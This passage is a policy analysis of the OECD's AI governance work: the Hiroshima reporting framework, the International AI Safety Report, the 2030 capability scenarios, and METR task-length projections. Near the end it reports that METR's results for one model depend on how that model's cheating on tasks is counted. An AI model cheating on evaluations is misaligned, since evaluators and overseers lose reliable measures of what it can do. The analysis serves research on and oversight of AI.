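*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is the most thorough outside assessment of the first reports. They reviewed the 24 reports available in late November 2025 and found them hard to compare. They also interviewed people who had designed or used the framework and surveyed 110 others, recruited through mailing lists and social media. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users. The shortest report was 9 pages long and the longest, from Microsoft,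 was 60.

Bogen and colleagues also judged most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or scores, and many did not separate what they already did from what they planned. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something but not how. Some of the most closely watched developers gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on links to policies they had published elsewhere.

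Their study is independent of the OECD, but less clearly independent of the companies. Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. Despite these ties, the authors recommended that companies state which parts of a report have been audited, who audited them and what they found.

Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participating organisations for the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a post on the Observatory's site. Many said that preparing the report had been as useful as publishing it, because legal, technical and management staff had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. That benefit doesn't depend on anyone outside the organisation reading the report. This is plausible, but the evidence comes only from organisations that chose to take part.

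The same researchers tested a system for scoring reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, and several participants objected strongly. They feared that rankings would discourage companies from reporting and reward those that were good at presenting themselves. The second fear has some basis, because a score for an unverified report would partly measure how well it was written. But comparison is one of the framework's stated purposes, and customers who compare two suppliers are ranking them even if the OECD doesn't publish a ranking. Companies with weaker practices also have the most to lose from comparison.

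Other organisations already make such judgements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, examined the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found that they had become fuller but "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". Linking the OECD's reports more closely to company policies would not fix gaps in those policies. Meta and xAI do not appear on the OECD's list of reports. Companies with poor practices can choose not to report, so the published reports probably make the industry look better than compulsory reporting would.

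The framework is therefore more useful as a public record than as proof of good conduct. Journalists, customers and regulators can later hold a company to a dated statement made under its name, provided that the statement is specific. Too many answers in the first round were too vague for this.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, at a business event beside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It had tested the questionnaire with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). Respondents now identify themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) and concentrate on the questions that fit their role. The new version is more structured, covers AI agents that carry out tasks with some independence, and lets organisations refer to entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy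 AI.

These changes respond to the complaints about unclear questions and should make the reports easier to compare, but they add no verification. The OECD's stated priority was wider participation, especially by small and medium-sized firms, and Deputy Secretary-General Yasushi Masaki presented the simpler form as a way to help them.

Participation has grown. By the time the new version came out, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. The OECD site listed 35 reports for 2026 by 19 November, compared with 25 in all of 2025. Sixteen of the 2025 participants had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 19 organisations were new. Ten of the 35 reports, including one from the Paris public transport operator RATP, came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had produced none the year before.

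Growth among the developers of the most capable models has been slower. Cohere, a Canadian developer, joined in 2026, but Amazon and the French company Mistral AI had not yet published reports under the new version, which they had pledged to use. No Chinese company has reported in either year. Gaps elsewhere are partly due to eligibility rules, which require an organisation to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or has adopted the OECD's AI Principles. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose companies could not take part. The OECD plans another analysis based on reports it received by 1 September 2026.

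### What the OECD took to India

The OECD promoted the framework again at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, this time inside the summit venue. On 17 February it held a session on company reporting with Japan's communications ministry, Microsoft and Infosys, an Indian technology company that had published its first report in December. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page, participants discussed how voluntary reports and joint work on testing could complement national policies.

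In his speech on 20 February, which Digital Watch transcribed, Cormann presented an AI Index that governments can use to measure their progress in applying the AI Principles, and guidance to help companies find and address harms connected with AI in their operations and business relationships. The OECD had released both the day before. Cormann also mentioned a common format for reporting AI incidents, which the OECD was still planning at the end of 2024. He said that the media had reported an average of 324 incidents and hazards a month in 2025, up from 92 in 2022. Greater press interest may again explain part of the rise.

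Much of the speech was about the economy. Cormann said that AI could add up to one percentage point a year to labour productivity over the next decade, and that about 27% of employment was in the occupations at highest risk of automation. The OECD and the International Labour Organization had compiled examples of how to retrain workers for the summit. Safety received more attention elsewhere on the programme. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* lists Cormann as a speaker in a session with Stuart Russell, who had co-chaired the AI Futures group and directs the association that organised the 2025 conference in Paris.

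The OECD also contributed to one of the summit's products, the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of resources for making AI trustworthy. GPAI's governing council set out the plan in a statement when it met in New Delhi on the day of Cormann's speech. The OECD staff who support the partnership would issue a call for more open-source tools, add them to the OECD's existing catalogue and contribute to the Commons (GPAI, 2026). The ministers on the council also wanted the Reporting Framework to become easier to use and to attract more participants. Version 2.0 of the framework appeared three months later.

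## The OECD's part in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the scientific review that the UK commissioned from Yoshua Bengio at Bletchley. According to the UK Government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), his team would summarise existing studies and identify priorities for new ones, but make no policy recommendations. At that stage, the OECD was a body that the Report might help, and it had no stated role in producing it. The second edition, published in the same month as the New Delhi summit, includes four scenarios of AI progress that OECD staff had already written.

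### How the Report is made

Each edition has appeared shortly before a summit. An interim version came out in May 2024 for Seoul, the first full Report in January 2025 for Paris, and the second in February 2026 for New Delhi. More than 30 people wrote the latest one under Bengio's leadership. Staff of the British AI Security Institute and of Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, act as the secretariat.

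Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two rounds of review. Outside specialists read early drafts, then the Expert Advisory Panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations read a combined draft. The writers adopt the comments they consider appropriate, and Bengio has final responsibility. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who give "technical feedback only" and do not approve the text.

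The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the previous edition covered. Bias and privacy are long-standing concerns of the OECD, whose scenarios the same edition adopted.

### The OECD's seat on the panel

The OECD was not represented on the Report's panel at first. The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), lists panel members only from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The panel helped to shape the Report's scope before commenting on the draft, so the OECD missed the formal chance to influence that scope.

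By January 2025 the OECD had a nominee on the panel, Jerry Sheehan, head of the directorate above the AI division, according to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The membership list in the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* notice shows that Sheehan's deputy, Audrey Plonk, held the seat in July 2025, while the second edition was in preparation.

On 14 November 2024, two of the Report's leaders, Bengio and Benjamin Prud'homme, Mila's vice-president for policy, presented the draft of the first full Report to the division's AI Futures group. Companies and civil society groups had already commented on the draft, and publication was less than three months away. The OECD's summary of the meeting suggests that the experts talked more about how to use such a report than about its findings. They wanted better ways of bringing scientific assessments into policymaking,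 and "a clear separation" between reports on the science of advanced AI and reports on how governments should respond.

That request matches the Report's rule against policy recommendations. It is more awkward for the OECD, which often combines evidence and advice, as it did in the AI Futures group's first report. The experts that day favoured a project closer to the science, which was to produce scenarios of what AI systems might be able to do and when. One expert argued that nobody could predict AI's effects without first understanding how the technology might develop.

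### Four scenarios for 2030

The OECD published the scenarios on 3 February 2026 in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026). Hamish Hobbs of the Strategic Foresight Unit drafted it with colleagues from the unit and the division, including Karine Perset. Sheehan and Plonk gave strategic direction, and delegations from nine governments commented on it. It is a working paper, so it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

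The authors reviewed evidence available up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, and revised the scenarios after comments from the AI Futures group. They also projected existing trends to make the scenarios more concrete, but did not assign them probabilities.

To describe capabilities consistently, they used the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial set of nine scales for comparing AI with human abilities. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed the scales. Each runs from 1 to 5, and 5 is roughly human level. The metacognition scale, for example, covers whether a system can check its own reasoning, judge how confident it should be and pick out relevant information. The table shows the scores for the best systems of late 2024 and the hypothetical scores for 2030. If progress stalls, the 2024 scores still apply in 2030.

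| Capability | Late 2024, or 2030 if progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
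| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scales are coarse. The late-2024 scores serve unchanged as the baseline for 2025, although AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in between.

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but they invent facts, need detailed instructions and lose track of longer work. Progress could stall if current methods reached fundamental limits or investment collapsed, and nobody came up with an advance as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The paper compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose greatly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound.

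If progress slows, AI systems become useful assistants. They complete well-defined tasks that take people hours or days and correct some of their own mistakes, but have trouble learning new skills after release. Bigger models and more training still improve the systems, but less than developers had hoped, and investors become more cautious. Antibiotic research slowed in a similar way, with researchers discovering many antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s, then fewer once they had found the easier ones.

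If progress continues, the advances of 2025 to 2030 would be as large as those of the previous five years. AI systems would carry out many month-long professional tasks, provided the work is entirely digital, while people set the goals and limits. Computing power and data would keep growing at current rates, and developers would find at least partial solutions to weaknesses such as poor memory. The precedent is Moore's law, under which chips' computing power doubled about every two years for five decades.

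If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive work and can pursue broad goals, revising them as circumstances change. Robots also improve but mostly lag behind people. Training runs grow, new breakthroughs arrive, and AI systems contribute more and more to AI research. The example given of such acceleration is DNA sequencing, where new techniques made costs fall faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

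Each scenario also has two variants with a different mix of abilities. In one, AI is capable at digital work but very limited in the physical world, and in the other, AI is superintelligent, meaning it exceeds human level in every cognitive ability. Bengio and colleagues adopted shortened versions of the four main scenarios in their chapter on capabilities and left out the variants.

Much of the uncertainty is about how much more progress recent training methods will bring. Developers now reward models for reasoning that leads to correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. If the skill transfers to other fields, the faster scenarios become more plausible. It is also unclear whether AI speeds up its own development. Hobbs and colleagues cite trials in which coding assistants helped developers complete 26% more tasks, and another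 in which the assistants slowed experienced developers by about 20%. Supplies seem a less immediate obstacle, since Hobbs and colleagues don't expect electricity to start limiting the growth of training runs until around 2030.

### Working one projection through

Software engineering has the best data for projecting the scenarios. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI spends on it. The OECD paper starts from a figure of 137 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months. From October 2025 to June 2030 is 56 months, enough for eight doublings at that rate:

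137 minutes × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or about 24 days

This projection assumes continued progress. If progress stalls, task length doubles only once more, to about four and a half hours. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last (seven months, then nine, then twelve), so task length doubles between four and five times, to about two days. If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and task length passes one month in early 2029. The authors stop there because they think the measure loses its meaning for longer tasks.

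The figures are based on a month of 43,830 minutes, so each "day" means 24 hours of human work. Twenty-four such days equal more than three months of full-time work at eight hours a day. The written description of the same scenario mentions tasks that would take a person "roughly a month", which does not quite match the figures.

The accelerating projection is the most fragile. The authors call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30%, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The formula also breaks down soon after 2030. Doubling times that shrink by a tenth each time can never add up to more than 70 months, which implies tasks of unlimited length by August 2031.

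### How the scenarios look in late 2026

AI's software abilities have grown faster than the paper projected for continued progress. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data as of October 2026, reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could complete tasks that take people about 4.9 hours, so it had passed the paper's 2030 projection for stalled progress before the OECD published the paper.

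An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17 hours in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours. If the trend has held since then, AI systems passed two days, the projection for slowed progress, in October 2026, and will reach 24 days, the projection for continued progress, in early 2028.

METR can no longer confirm such dates. It warns on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. The result can also depend on how METR counts cheating. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 when it left those attempts out and more than 270 when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these results robust.

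The Report's projection also underestimated the pace of progress. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that if the trend continued, AI systems could complete hours-long software projects with an 80% success rate by 2027 or 2028. Two months later, the early Mythos Preview could complete projects about three hours long at that success rate.

The written descriptions support a similar conclusion. In software, AI has clearly passed the paper's 2030 scenario for stalled progress. It has also reached parts of the scenario for slowed progress, including software tasks that take a person a day or more and researcher-level reasoning in mathematics. It has not been shown to complete the month-long projects in the scenario for continued progress. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they do not test robots or social skills.

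Progress could still stall from today's higher level, and the OECD authors allow for a plateau that begins in 2027. But a government that planned around their description of stalled progress would be planning for weaker systems than it can already buy. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a separate national exercise, includes trajectories in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off, but none in which it has stopped.

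A range of outcomes from standstill to superhuman ability is hard to prove wrong, and without probabilities it gives ministers little help in setting priorities. Bengio and colleagues supplied some probabilities by citing forecasts from elsewhere. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while skilled general forecasters put it at 8%.

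The OECD says on its website that the paper "contributed empirical foresight" to the Report. Many of the same people shaped both, so the paper was not an independent check on the Report. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, including Bengio, who chairs the Report, six of its senior advisers, and someone who worked at the British institute that helps run its secretariat. Five members of the Report's team also gave input on the paper.

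### Who should run such assessments

The Report initially had a one-year mandate, and by mid-2024 experts were discussing what should follow. That July, the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on the question. The workshop led to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024). They considered the interim report the most significant step yet towards a global understanding of advanced AI's risks, but saw clear limits. Most of the countries involved were rich, the UK had set the procedures alone, and the writers could not use companies' unpublished data. Ireland's panel member had also objected that the overall tone was too negative.

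Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years and involve governments closely, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Governments approve that panel's summaries line by line, which gives the findings political weight, but the whole process takes five to seven years. Independent scientists would write the other report each year and cover only the risks from advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues feared that the scientists' report could lose its speed, focus and independence if the UN ran both.

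They suggested three possible hosts for the scientists' report. The network of AI safety institutes was the logical successor but had an uncertain future. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. The OECD had "a strong track record of similar work" but was "somewhat exclusive".

Governments have since carried out much of this plan, but without choosing a host. The UN has set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and Bengio's narrower report continues alongside it. The British institute and Mila still provide the report's secretariat, and the British state owns its copyright.

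The main argument for moving the Report to the OECD is continuity. The OECD's permanent staff and existing network of experts would make the Report less dependent on one government. The scenarios paper also showed that OECD staff can publish on a subject as contentious as superintelligence and produce technical work that the Report's writers want to use.

The obvious objection to the OECD's role is that China, Kenya and Nigeria have nominees on the Report's panel but are not OECD members. The partnership with GPAI partly solves this problem, since Brazil and India, also non-members, commented on the scenarios paper through their GPAI delegations.

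The Report's independence would be harder to secure at the OECD. Bengio has said it was important that the UK agreed to leave the scientists completely free, and 38 governments would have to make the same promise. The OECD also exists partly to advise those governments on policy, which would make it harder to maintain the separation its own experts asked for in November 2024. The current arrangement avoids most of these difficulties, because OECD staff publish their analysis under their own names and the Report's writers decide what to use. However, it does not settle who would run the Report if the UK withdrew its support.
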